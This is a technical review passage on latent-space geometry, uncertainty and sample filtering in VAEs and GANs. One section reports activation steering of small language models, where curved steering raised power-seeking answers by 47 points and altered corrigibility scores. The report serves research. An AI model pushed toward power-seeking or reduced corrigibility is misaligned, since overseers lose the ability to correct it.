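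These statistics probably overstate certainty, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 trained models and so are not independent. The coefficient of variation can also fall without the distances varying less. If a distance averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient is 20%. Adding a constant 10 to every measurement halves it to 10%. A penalty that lengthened all paths by similar amounts would have the same effect, and the published test does not distinguish this from a real gain in stability.

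Stable distances also don't show that the outputs along a path are valid. Thirty decoders could all fill a hole with the same blurry blend, and the path through it would then have nearly the same length under each decoder. Checking validity requires a separate test, such as running a classifier on the decoded points.

### Which quantities survive retraining

Here, a quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the data equally well gives the same value for it. That value need not reflect anything about how the data arose. In 2025, Syrota and colleagues gave the extreme example of a distance that is 1 between any two different codes, which is identifiable but carries almost no information about the data.

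They proved that geodesic distances are identifiable under the conditions described earlier, and showed the same for angles, areas, volumes and curvature. Averages are less straightforward because the mean on a curved surface, usually defined as the point with the smallest average squared geodesic distance to the data, may not be unique. The full set of such points is identifiable, but a program typically returns just one of them. The mean is certain to be unique if the data occupy a small enough region given the surface's curvature, and one could in principle check this. More widely spread data can also have a unique mean.

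Two equivalent models decode to the same surface, so any length measured along it is the same for both, even where the surface crosses a gap between classes. The theorem therefore applies equally to paths through real images and paths through blends. It also concerns the pull-back metric of a single decoder, whereas the experiments used eight decoders and computed an energy by comparing different ones at neighboring points. That energy is not a pull-back metric, so the theorem does not directly explain why the measured distances were stable.

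*Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) uses decoder-based distances to match separately trained networks. It describes each data point by its distances to a fixed set of reference examples, so that descriptions from different networks could match even when the latent coordinates do not. Computing every geodesic would be slow, so the method instead decodes the straight line between two points in latent space and measures the result.

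They compared this straight-line shortcut with optimized geodesics for 100 MNIST digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, using a simple autoencoder for each. The two methods ranked the pairs' energies almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 1.00. The straight line only has to preserve the order of the distances, which it can do even if some of its points decode to invalid images. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that geodesics of a single deterministic decoder can also leave the data manifold. Getting networks to agree is therefore much easier than finding a path on which every point is valid.

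### Steering language models

Activations are the lists of numbers that one layer of a neural network passes to the next. Researchers can steer a language model by changing its activations while it generates text. The usual method, linear steering, collects activations for two contrasting kinds of text and adds a multiple of the difference between their averages to the model's activations. A large addition may produce activations unlike any that real text would cause, much as a straight line in latent space can leave the training data.

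*Curveball Steering* measures the geometry of activations by training an ensemble of VAEs on them and averaging the VAEs' pull-back metrics. It then divides the geodesic distance between two codes by the straight-line distance. For 500 random pairs in each of four concepts, many ratios were well above 1, which the paper interprets as evidence against a flat activation space. The method does not steer along geodesics of the averaged metric.

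That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone. The geodesic distance is in units of activation, while the straight-line distance is in arbitrary latent units. A decoder that multiplies every code by 5 gives a ratio of 5 everywhere, although its output space is flat. A decoder that stretches different directions by different amounts also gives ratios that vary between pairs of codes. Each VAE also has its own encoder, so averaging their metrics at one code may combine metrics for unrelated activations.

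The steering uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which describes each activation by 20 numbers that can depend on its coordinates and their products. The method moves these numbers in a straight line from the average of one kind of text toward the average of the other, then approximately converts the result back into an activation, so the activation follows a curved path. It also adds back the part of the original activation that the 20 numbers don't capture.

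The experiments used two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On multiple-choice questions about four behaviors, curved steering shifted answers more than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons. In the Llama model, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. In the Phi model, it raised corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) by 93.4 points, compared with 2.1 for linear steering. The exception was corrigibility in the Llama model, where linear steering produced a gain of 21 points and curved steering 17.

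For free-form text, where another language model rated traits such as humor and rudeness, curved steering did better in three comparisons, worse in four, and tied in one. In the Llama model, curved steering raised the rudeness score by 26.1 points out of 100, while linear steering raised it by 85.7.

These scores measure changes in behavior, not how close the activations stayed to normal ones. The direct evidence on closeness comes from artificial data on spheres of adjustable curvature. On the most strongly curved spheres, curved steering strayed about a third as far from the surface as linear steering did. This supports following a curved surface when there is one, but it doesn't test the ensemble's uncertainty estimate.

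### When all the decoders make the same mistake

Ensembles measure disagreement between decoders, which is only part of the error. If the decoders share an error of 10 at some latent code and vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is about 1, while a typical decoder's error is about 10. Using different starting weights does not remove errors caused by the shared architecture, training objective or data.

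An ensemble of decoders can agree on a blend between two classes. In Kalinin's two-class model, the best output at the midpoint is the average of the two prototypes. If enough training codes fall there, all the decoders will learn that average. Which class a code came from is still uncertain, but this uncertainty is aleatoric, so disagreement between decoders doesn't measure it. In one example from their 2025 experiments, Syrota and colleagues show a geodesic from a 7 to a 0 that crosses class boundaries at places with little uncertainty. Ensemble disagreement doesn't keep the path away from a boundary at such places, even if the images there are neither digit.

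Training the models separately doesn't guarantee better detection either. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested an existing method that trains five VAEs independently and scores an image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance between models. With house numbers as the training data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, its AUROC was 0.293, which means a random photograph scored as more familiar than a random house number about 71% of the time. The average likelihood may have caused much of this error, but subtracting the variance wasn't enough to correct it.

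Far from the data, more training examples can make the problem worse. Suppose the true output in the one-weight example equals z up to z = 2 and stays at 2 after that. All the training codes are at distance 1, so the data don't show the bend. At z = 10, where the correct output is 2, decoders sampled after 100 examples predict about 10, give or take 1. After 10,000 examples at the same codes, they predict about 10, give or take 0.1.

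## Latent metrics and samplers built from the encoded training data

Estimating a decoder's uncertainty requires either a variance function whose form is chosen in advance or a set of decoders that may share the same mistake. A simpler approach is to measure how far a latent code lies from the encoded training data, which is available as soon as training ends. A metric based on this measure can make latent distances longer where encoded points are scarce, even if the decoder's output hardly changes there.

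### Bumps around the encoded points

Chadebec, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation in High Dimensional Low Sample Size Setting*, define a latent metric G through its inverse:

$$G^{-1}(z)=\sum_i L_iL_i^\top\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-c_i\|^2}{T^2}\right)+\lambda I.$$

Each cᵢ is the center of the encoder's distribution for one training example. An extra network outputs the matrix Lᵢ, which sets the height of the bump around cᵢ in each direction. T sets the width of all the bumps, and λ is a small constant. Near the data, the bumps make the inverse metric large, so the metric is small and steps count as short. Far from the data, only the λ term remains in the inverse, so the metric is large and steps count as long.

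With one latent dimension and a single bump of height 1, T = 1 and λ = 0.01, the metric multiplies the length of a small step at distance r from the bump's center by 1/√(e^(−r²) + 0.01).

| Distance from center | Cost per unit of distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 9.9 |
| Very far | 10 |

The metric's length per unit of latent distance is capped at 1/√λ. Unlike the barrier from a precision network, it doesn't fall again farther out, so every step through empty space adds length. The cap also limits detours around a gap. If the length per unit is about 1 within the data, a detour through the data is shorter under the metric than a direct crossing of empty space only when it covers less than about ten times the latent distance. Dividing λ by 100 raises the cap from 10 to 100, but the distance at which the bump shrinks to λ increases only from 2.1 to 3.0.

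### Sampling near the data

The local volume factor, √det G, is the ratio of a small region's volume under the metric to its ordinary volume. Chadebec and colleagues sample codes with a density proportional to √det G⁻¹, which is high on the bumps. They restrict sampling to a bounded region because λ would otherwise give infinite total weight to the empty space beyond it. Their sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the code as a moving particle and steers it using the slope of the log density.

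They tested this on 500 handwritten digits, training a separate VAE for each digit class. To isolate the sampler's effect, they sampled the same VAEs both from the prior and with the new sampler. A classifier trained on real images recognized 63.1% of the samples from the prior as the intended digit, and 88.1% of those from the new sampler. When they trained the classifier only on generated images, its accuracy on real ones was 82.0% using samples from the prior and 90.1% using those from the new sampler, close to the 90.6% from training on real images. Because each VAE saw only one class, the poor samples must have come from badly covered regions within that class rather than from blends of different digits.

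A simpler method, fitting a mixture of two Gaussians to the codes of a regularized autoencoder, did about as well on this dataset, with 91.7% and 90.8% on the same two tests. The new sampler did slightly better on the second test when some digits were rare (86.2% against 85.5%) and on handwritten letters (82.6% against 80.3%).

The main application was distinguishing brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. Chadebec and colleagues trained one VAE per diagnosis and added 10,000 generated scans to the classifier's training data. The balanced accuracy reported below is the average of the accuracies on the two groups. The second test set came from a separate study that supplied no training data.

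| Real training scans | Classifier | Same study: real only | Same study: with generated scans | Other study: real only | Other study: with generated scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Standard | 66.3% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| 453 | Standard | 77.7% | 86.3% | 78.4% | 85.1% |
| 100 | Tuned | 75.5% | 78.0% | 75.6% | 81.9% |
| 453 | Tuned | 85.5% | 86.7% | 81.9% | 84.3% |

The gains are much smaller with a tuned classifier. On the first test set, with 100 scans, tuning alone helped more than the generated scans did, although the tuning had used all 453 scans. These comparisons include no scans drawn from the prior, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the metric.

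### Using the encoder's covariances

Chadebec and Allassonnière (2022), in *A Geometric Perspective on Variational Autoencoders*, build a metric from an ordinary VAE without changing its training. For each training example, the encoder already returns a mean μᵢ and a covariance Σᵢ. If Σᵢ is narrow in some direction, a small move in that direction probably changes the output a lot. Under simplifying assumptions, such as codes that stay close to their means, they show that Σᵢ⁻¹ equals JᵀJ + I, the pull-back metric plus the identity. The encoder therefore provides an approximate pull-back metric at the training codes without anyone computing a Jacobian. Bumps ωᵢ extend it to other codes:

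$$G(z)=\sum_i\Sigma_i^{-1}\,\omega_i(z)+\lambda e^{-\tau\|z\|^2}I.$$

This time the sum defines G rather than its inverse, so volume is large near the data, and the sampling density is proportional to √det G. Distances are also short in empty space, so shortest paths under G could leave the data, as they did through Hauberg's "teleports". Chadebec and Allassonnière instead interpolate by minimizing the integral of 1/√det G(γ(t)) over time. This integral has no term for speed, so a curve can reduce it by moving slowly where volume is large and quickly across gaps, and the result may depend on how one represents the curve.

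They compared sampling methods on four image datasets. The first three columns of FID scores below come from the same trained VAE.

| Dataset | Gaussian prior | Mixture of ten Gaussians | Volume-based sampling | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40.7 | 13.1 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| House numbers | 83.6 | 52.3 | 47.0 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 162.6 | 138.3 | 93.5 | 114.6 |
| Celebrity faces | 64.1 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 52.0 |

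On CIFAR-10, the sampler raised precision from 0.10 with the prior to 0.71, and recall from 0.32 to 0.68. On the other three datasets, the mixture of Gaussians accounts for much of the improvement, so much of the benefit there comes simply from sampling near the codes. Adding the sampler to four other kinds of autoencoder also improved seven of eight results.

A further test with another VAE implementation separates the effect of badly placed codes from that of the decoder's limits. On celebrity faces, FID was 70.8 for samples from the prior, 37.9 for volume-based sampling and 34.3 for reconstructions of real faces. Better placement of the codes removed about 90% of the gap between prior samples and reconstructions. On MNIST, however, the volume-based samples scored 9.9 and the reconstructions 14.8. Samples are unlikely to be more valid than reconstructions of real digits, so small differences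 in FID are weak evidence of differences in validity.

Chadebec and Allassonnière also cut the training sets to 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000 images. Volume-based sampling still gave better FID than the other methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the advantage of fitting a mixture of Gaussians faded on small subsets of CIFAR-10. In another test, they used 416 brain scans, 100 of them from people with Alzheimer's disease. A classifier trained only on generated scans reached a balanced accuracy of 85.4%, while one trained on the real scans reached 66.2%. Most of this gain came from balancing the two groups, since repeating scans from the smaller group gave 81.8%.

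The formula alone doesn't explain why the samples stay near the data. The factor with τ is there only to make the total volume finite, and Chadebec and Allassonnière set τ below computer precision. If τ is 10⁻¹⁶, λ is 0.01 and there are two latent dimensions, the λ term contributes about 3 × 10¹⁴ to the total volume, while a single isolated bump of width ρ contributes only πρ². Almost all of the distribution therefore lies in empty space, and a sampler that ran long enough would end up there.

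A typical run of the published sampler makes only 100 moves of roughly 0.1 per coordinate and can start at an encoded point, so it has little chance to move far from the encoded data. This may also explain why changing λ from 10⁻⁶ to 1 had little effect on FID. Such a short run will seldom cross from one cluster to another, so the mix of classes in the samples probably depends on where the runs start.

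### A random walk as the prior

Instead of changing the sampler after training, Kalatzis, Eklund and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders with Riemannian Brownian Motion Priors*, replace the Gaussian prior itself. Brownian motion is a random walk made of very small steps. Run for a time t in flat space, it produces an ordinary Gaussian with variance t. Kalatzis and colleagues run it under the decoder-based metric with a precision network, so their method does rely on decoder uncertainty. The density of the end point is approximately

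$$p(z)\approx(2\pi t)^{-d/2}\sqrt{\frac{\det G(z)}{\det G(\mu)}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell(z,\mu)^2}{2t}\right),$$

where d is the number of latent dimensions, μ is the starting point and ℓ is geodesic distance. Training learns only one extra number for the prior, t, but it has to compute geodesic distances throughout. To generate a code, one takes a series of Gaussian steps with covariance proportional to G⁻¹, which are short where the metric is large.

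With ten latent dimensions, the lower bound on the log-likelihood for MNIST was 1,111 with a Gaussian prior, 1,117 with a learned mixture prior and 1,170 with the Brownian prior. For Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 525, 774 and 959. The reconstruction and KL terms published for the Brownian prior on MNIST add up to about 1,223, not 1,170, but the Brownian prior has the highest bound with either figure.

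These gains came from better reconstruction. On MNIST the KL term rose from 2.2 to 57.8, so the bound doesn't show that the new prior matches the codes better.

The random walks are more direct evidence. Kalatzis and colleagues found that most walks stayed among the encoded digits, and that those run for longer than the learned time slowed or turned back at the edge of the data. Image quality sometimes dropped when a walk passed between classes. This prior has a single starting point, so it cannot completely avoid the gaps between classes that a walk must cross to reach the others.

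### Learning the surface or flattening it

A large metric only discourages a path from leaving the data. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* instead makes staying on the latent manifold a constraint. It adds noise to encoded points and trains a network Π to remove it, so that Π approximately maps any code to the nearest point on the manifold. The function

$$\zeta(z)=z-\Pi(z)$$

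is then close to zero on the manifold and larger elsewhere. To find a path, an optimizer minimizes the sum of squared distances between neighboring points while requiring ζ to be zero at each of them. The distances can be ordinary latent distances or distances between decoded outputs. The method works with an existing autoencoder, since the network Π trains separately.

The constraint is only as accurate as the learned projection. Suppose the codes form two identical clusters on opposite sides of the origin. A denoiser that minimizes squared error returns the average of the clean codes that could have produced its input, and at the origin that average is the origin. ζ is therefore zero there, so an empty point between the clusters counts as part of the manifold. The constraint also applies only at the chosen points, so consecutive points can lie on opposite sides of a gap. Extending a geodesic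 beyond its endpoints is even harder because small numerical errors grow exponentially along the way.

Another option is to train the model so that straight latent lines are already good paths. Biologists often model a cell's development as a straight line between latent codes, although nothing in ordinary VAE training makes such a line follow the data. Palma, Rybakov and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation*, add a penalty to the training objective:

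$$\mathcal L_{\text{flat}}=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\,\|M(z)-\alpha I\|_F^2.$$

M is the Fisher–Rao metric pulled back through a decoder whose output distribution suits counts of gene activity. The penalty is the sum of squared differences between the entries of M and those of αI, where α is a learned scale. If M equaled αI everywhere, every geodesic would be a straight line. On simulated data, the penalty made the latent space approximately flat without worsening reconstruction. On real cells, the method improved the reconstruction of developmental paths.

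Palma and colleagues assume that a single shortest path joins any two points, and that the cells are dense enough for flatness at the observed points to extend between them. They consider the first assumption suitable for one-way processes, such as a cell maturing into a specialized type. That assumption fails for a cycle, since two equally short arcs join opposite points on a circle. The flatness penalty also applies only to codes that the encoder produces, so it doesn't constrain the decoder in large gaps between those codes. A straight line across such a gap could still decode to invalid cells.

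### When change runs in one direction

Blanchard and Allassonnière compared five latent metrics, using VAEs with 64 latent dimensions. Full decoder-based metrics required too much memory. One Jacobian for their 256 × 256 images has about 4.2 million entries, and optimizing a path requires a Jacobian at every point and may also require its derivatives. As a compromise, they computed pull-back metrics at selected codes and interpolated between them with bumps.

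One dataset contained artificial head scans in which the area of a dark ellipse represented tumor size. The other contained photographs of growing komatsuna plants, with leaf area as the measure of growth. Each path joined a smaller example to a larger one. The order score, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if the size increases at every step and about 0 if it rises and falls at random. The Fréchet wavelet distance compares the generated images with real ones, and lower values are better.

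| Metric | Scans: order | Scans: wavelet distance | Plants: order | Plants: wavelet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 4.67 |
| Local spread of codes | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 4.02 |
| Bumps with learned weights | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 4.28 |
| Encoder covariances | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 3.76 |
| Pull-back metric at selected codes | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 6.07 |

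Most of the data-based metrics gave more realistic images than straight lines did, but the images were often in a worse order. This may be because a path kept close to encoded examples passes through whichever ones are nearby, and the tumors or leaves they show vary in size. Blanchard and Allassonnière attribute the good order along straight lines to the Gaussian prior, which tends to leave few holes in the region the codes occupy.

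All five metrics are symmetric, so a step costs the same in either direction, even though a plant doesn't normally grow backward. Blanchard and Allassonnière therefore add a direction-dependent term to the cost of a small step v:

$$F_z(v)=\sqrt{v^\top G(z)\,v}+\omega(z)^\top v.$$

This is called a Randers metric. In one dimension with G = 1 and ω = −0.5, a unit step forward has length 0.5 and a unit step back has length 1.5. The method learns ω by training a small network to separate each code's neighbors into those at an earlier stage and those at a later one. This requires a measurement of progress for every training image, but not repeated images of the same patient or plant.

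If ω is the gradient of some function ψ, the new term adds ψ(z₁) − ψ(z₀) to the length of every path from z₀ to z₁, so the shortest path stays the same. Interpolation indeed changed little in most of the experiments.

The direction-dependent term greatly changed extrapolation, in which paths start from one image. Under the symmetric metrics, these paths had average order scores between −0.12 and 0.03. With the term added, four of the five metrics scored at least 0.99 on both datasets. The fifth, the pull-back metric at selected codes, scored 0.59 on the scans and 0.36 on the plants.

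However, the comparison gave the two kinds of metric different information. The symmetric paths started in random directions, while the others started almost exactly along the direction learned from the progress labels and kept drawing new directions around it. Without those labels, scores near zero are expected. A competing method that used them scored 0.97 on the scans and 0.87 on the plants. The experiment therefore shows that extrapolation needs a direction, but not that the metric has to include it.

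The main results also give no wavelet distances for the extrapolated images, so images that score well on order could show tumors that grow steadily but look wrong. Results for individual metrics are unstable too. On the scans, a second set of results for the same nominal settings gave 0.48 instead of 1.0 for encoder covariances, and 0.95 instead of 0.59 for the pull-back metric at selected codes.

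### Near the data but still invalid

A code that lies between training codes can decode to an invalid output. In Kalinin's two-class model, the class centers are at 0.95 and −0.95, and the decoder outputs a blend of the two classes at zero. With one bump of height 1 at each center, λ = 0.01 and T = 1, the metric multiplies the length of a small step by 1.10 at zero and by 0.98 at a class center, so it barely penalizes crossing between the classes. With T = 0.3, the factor at zero rises to almost 10.

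Chadebec and Allassonnière warn that if the bumps are too narrow, the data split into disconnected regions and the sampler only reproduces the codes it was built on. They set the width to the largest distance from any center to its nearest neighbor, so one isolated center widens every bump.

A suitable width can be hard to find in high dimensions. Suppose 1,000 codes come from a standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions. Two codes are typically about 11 apart, but each is only about 8 from the origin. With T = 4 and bumps of height 1, the bumps add up to about 18 at the origin and 1.3 at a typical code, so the metric makes distances shortest around the origin, where there are no codes. With T = 2, the metric is close to its cap almost everywhere between codes, so it barely favors one path over another. Real codes often have more structure than this, which should make it easier to choose a width.

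The encoder also determines which points are neighbors. A change of latent coordinates such as Hauberg's swirl would change the sum of the bumps, so metrics built from latent distances depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the pull-back metric. The encoder can also place an unfamiliar input among the training codes, as can happen with a robot's target outside its demonstrations, and the code's distance from the encoded data then won't show that the input is unfamiliar.

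## Truncating and rejecting samples from a trained generator

Metrics built from encoded training data need an encoder, which a GAN doesn't have. It is simpler to leave the trained generator unchanged and filter its outputs. A continuous generator that covers separate classes must produce some invalid outputs, but users can discard them. Researchers developed the main filters for GANs, mostly between 2018 and 2022. Some exclude certain latent codes, and others screen the finished images.

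### Drawing codes closer to the center

BigGAN made the truncation trick popular. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained it on codes from a standard Gaussian. When generating images, they redrew any coordinate whose magnitude exceeded a chosen threshold. This moves codes toward the origin, where the generator tends to produce typical examples of a class. Individual images improve but become more alike.

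They measured the trade-off with FID and the Inception score, which is high when a classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary across images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, mild truncation improved FID from 8.7 to 7.7 and raised the Inception score from 99 to 127. Stronger truncation raised the Inception score to 206 but worsened FID to 25. Unlike the Inception score, FID penalizes a lack of variety within a class.

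The trick requires a generator that can decode codes it almost never saw in training. BigGAN's model for 128-pixel images has 120 latent coordinates, so a typical training code has a norm of about 11. With a threshold of 0.5, the typical norm is only about 3.1, far inside the Gaussian shell. Some of Brock and colleagues' larger models produced images with saturated colors from such codes. To make the generator smoother, they added a penalty called orthogonal regularization for each weight matrix W:

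$$R(W)=\beta\,\big\|W^\top W\odot(\mathbf 1-I)\big\|_F^2,\qquad \beta=10^{-4}.$$

Here **1** is a matrix of ones, so multiplying by **1** − I removes the diagonal. The penalty therefore discourages a layer's filters from resembling each other but doesn't restrict their size. With the penalty, 60% of the models tolerated truncation, compared with 16% without it.

Truncation can also increase the share of invalid samples if the center of the latent space lies between classes. In the two-class example with D = L, the best generator has an invalid slab from −0.5 to 0.5, which contains 38% of the prior. Halving the standard deviation of the codes would put 68% of them in the slab. BigGAN's class labels reduce this risk.

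### Letting the discriminator choose

Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, used the discriminator, which GAN users normally discard after training. Let p_d be the density of the data and p_g the density of the generated samples. Rejection sampling keeps a sample x with probability

$$\frac{p_d(x)}{M\,p_g(x)},\qquad M=\max_x\frac{p_d(x)}{p_g(x)}.$$

If the generator covers all the data and M is finite, the samples that remain follow the data distribution exactly.

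A GAN has no formula for the generator's density p_g, but the best possible discriminator outputs D(x) = p_d(x)/(p_d(x) + p_g(x)), where p_d is the data density. The ratio p_d(x)/p_g(x) is therefore D(x)/(1 − D(x)). An image that scores 0.8 has a ratio of 4 and one that scores 0.2 has a ratio of 0.25, so rejection sampling keeps the first 16 times as often.

This works only if the discriminator is a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for estimating probabilities. Many GANs use other losses, which produce scores that don't estimate probabilities. Azadi and colleagues' ImageNet model used one of these losses, so they added a layer to its discriminator and trained that layer to tell 10,000 real images from 10,000 generated ones.

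The exact rule also rejects almost everything. Azadi and colleagues estimated M from 10,000 samples, and 98.9% of samples then had an acceptance probability below one in 10,000. They therefore shifted the probabilities upward. When the ratios are far below M, the shifted rule is approximately

$$a(x)\approx\frac{r(x)}{r(x)+c},$$

where r is the ratio and c is the ratio that gets an even chance of acceptance. With c = 1, ratios of 0.1 and 10 give acceptance probabilities of 9% and 91%. The exact rule would favor the second image a hundredfold, while this one favors it only tenfold, so the samples no longer follow the data distribution exactly.

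On a grid of 25 Gaussian clusters, the filter raised the share of samples close to a cluster from 70% to 90% without reducing the number of clusters covered. A hard threshold with the same acceptance rate missed five clusters. If a generator produces one kind of image twice as often as it should, the ratio for those images is one half. The probabilistic filter rejects some of them, but a threshold above one half rejects them all. On ImageNet, the filter improved FID from 14.79 to 13.57 and the Inception score from 62.4 to 76.1.

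However, the discriminator may have overfit its training images. Brock and colleagues' discriminators were over 98% accurate on training photographs but only 50–55% on held-out ones. A filter based on such a discriminator could favor images that resemble particular training examples.

*Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2021) also objects that real and generated images probably lie on thin manifolds that barely intersect, so the true ratio is zero for almost every generated image. A perfect discriminator would then reject nearly all of them, including the good ones. The method presumably works because discriminators are imperfect in practice and give higher scores to better images.

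Their alternative trains a small network to assign a weight w(z) to each latent code. The weights minimize an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn the generated distribution into the real one. It remains informative even when the two distributions don't overlap. The sampler accepts a code with probability w(z)/m, where m caps the weights, and decodes only the codes it accepts.

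On celebrity faces, this raised precision from 74.2% to 80.4% and lowered recall from 60.7% to 55.7%. It took 4.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.6 without a filter. A discriminator-based filter took 49 milliseconds and reached 79.5% precision with 57.3% recall, so the main advantage of working in latent space was speed.

### Dropping codes where the output changes fastest

Tanielian and colleagues' Jacobian-based truncation needs neither a discriminator nor further training. It relies on the output changing quickly in the gaps between classes, and scores each code by the squared norm of the generator's Jacobian,

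$$\|J(z)\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial G_i(z)}{\partial z_j}\right)^2,$$

which is also the sum of the pull-back metric's diagonal entries. It then discards a chosen share of samples with the highest scores.

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine et al., 2019) found a similar pattern in a different kind of GAN, where images that changed a lot after a small step in latent space tended to be malformed. The paper suggests that training stretches the latent regions that give good images and squeezes bad images into small regions where the output changes rapidly.

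Calculating the norm exactly by backpropagation takes one pass for each output number, or 784 for an MNIST digit. Tanielian and colleagues instead estimate it from small random perturbations:

$$\|J(z)\|_F^2\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|G(z+\varepsilon_i)-G(z)\|^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

They found that N = 10 gave consistent results, with σ between 0.0001 and 0.01. Each score therefore requires decoding 11 images. If the output changes equally in 100 latent directions, the estimate has a typical error of about 4%. If it changes in only one direction, as it might at a boundary between two classes, the error is about 45%. That is accurate enough to find very steep regions but not to rank regions of similar steepness.

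In Kalinin's two-class model, the filter removes almost exactly the wall between the classes. The wall runs from −0.116 to 0.116, and dropping the steepest 10% of prior samples removes the codes between −0.126 and 0.126. On a GAN trained on nine Gaussian clusters, keeping the 70% of samples with the lowest norms gave almost perfect precision. The gains on images were smaller.

| Dataset | Samples kept | Precision | Recall | FID |
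|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 91.2% | 93.7% | 24.3 |
| MNIST | 90% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 26.9 |
| MNIST | 80% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 33.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 86.3% | 88.2% | 259.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 257.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 89.8% | 84.9% | 396.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 74.3% | 70.3% | 634.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 76.0% | 69.4% | 631.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 76.9% | 68.6% | 725.0 |

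(The FID values use a separate classifier for each dataset, so they aren't comparable with FID values from other papers.)

These figures imply that most of the discarded images were acceptable. Precision on MNIST rose from 91.2% to 93.3%, so about 83% of the discarded fifth must have passed the precision test. The filter removed about 39% of the invalid digits, while discarding a fifth at random would have removed 20%. A high norm is therefore useful as a warning, but it is weak evidence that any single image is invalid.

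On MNIST, keeping 80% of the samples roughly matched the precision of the mixture of generators described earlier. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave higher precision than either mixture method, but lower recall. Tanielian and colleagues argue that FID is a poor measure for separate classes because it treats each dataset as a single Gaussian. But FID also worsens when variety falls, and recall fell too, so the higher FID values probably partly reflect a real loss of variety.

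They also compared Jacobian-based truncation with the truncation trick on individual BigGAN classes, using a model trained to tolerate the trick. The Jacobian-based method did better on varied classes such as "bubble" and "house finch". The truncation trick suited simpler classes such as "parachute", where it reached high precision. This fits the geometry, because moving codes toward the center helps when a class has one typical form but can move them into a gap when it has several.

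Issenhuth and colleagues retested the method in 2022 on TransGAN, a GAN built from transformers. On CIFAR-10, precision rose only slightly, from 72.8% to 73.3%, while recall fell from 62.6% to 61.2%. On STL-10, another set of photographs, precision rose from 75.7% to 78.1% and recall fell from 60.1% to 57.6%.

### Rare images and flat regions

Truncation can remove real but uncommon data entirely. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, tested this on StyleGAN2, a face generator that first maps each code to an intermediate code w. Its version of truncation moves w toward the average intermediate code w̄:

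$$w'=\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w).$$

Setting ψ = 1 leaves every code unchanged, and setting ψ = 0 replaces every code with the average one. Annotators perceived 4% of the faces in a sample of the training data as Black, and the generator preserved this share without truncation. At ψ = 0.5 the share fell to zero, although annotators rated the truncated images higher in quality. When Maluleke and colleagues trained a generator on a dataset with 80% Black faces, truncation increased the share of Black faces instead, so truncation favors whichever group is in the majority.

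Jacobian-based truncation may also discard rare data. In Kalinin's model, a rare class occupies a small latent region. If a rare class varies as much as a common one but its region is a fifth as wide, the output must change about five times as fast, so the filter will give good examples high scores and may reject them. Tanielian and colleagues found high norms for varied ImageNet classes such as "cornet" and "football helmet", so a single threshold for all classes would remove more of their images. Ranking images within each class avoids this imbalance but requires class labels.

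Discriminator rejection sampling can, in principle, correct an imbalance between classes. If the generator underproduces a rare class, the ratio for that class is above one, so the filter keeps a larger share of its samples. But no filter can restore a class that the generator never produces.

A high Jacobian norm indicates a boundary, not distance from the training data. Where the generator's output has leveled off far from the data, the norm is low, so Jacobian-based truncation would rank a distorted image among the safest. This seldom matters for random samples, because the prior rarely produces such codes, but it matters more when a user or an optimizer chooses the code. The discriminator and the latent weighting network are no more reliable for such codes, since their training also used codes from the prior.

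### What later generators kept

Later GANs reduced the variation that Jacobian-based truncation relies on. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 with a penalty that encourages the generator to change the image by equal amounts for steps of equal size in the intermediate latent space. *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) measured the Jacobian norm in one such model and found an average of about 80.1 with a spread of 16.7. Ranking samples by this norm therefore separates them less well, although the network that maps the original codes to intermediate ones can still have steep regions.

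Issenhuth and colleagues (2022) instead build truncation into training. They choose several equally spaced directions in latent space and accept only codes that lie far enough along at least one of them. The generator never trains on codes near the boundaries between these directions, so it can put its transitions there without producing bad samples. On CIFAR-10, this raised TransGAN's precision from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its recall from 62.6% to 59.2%.

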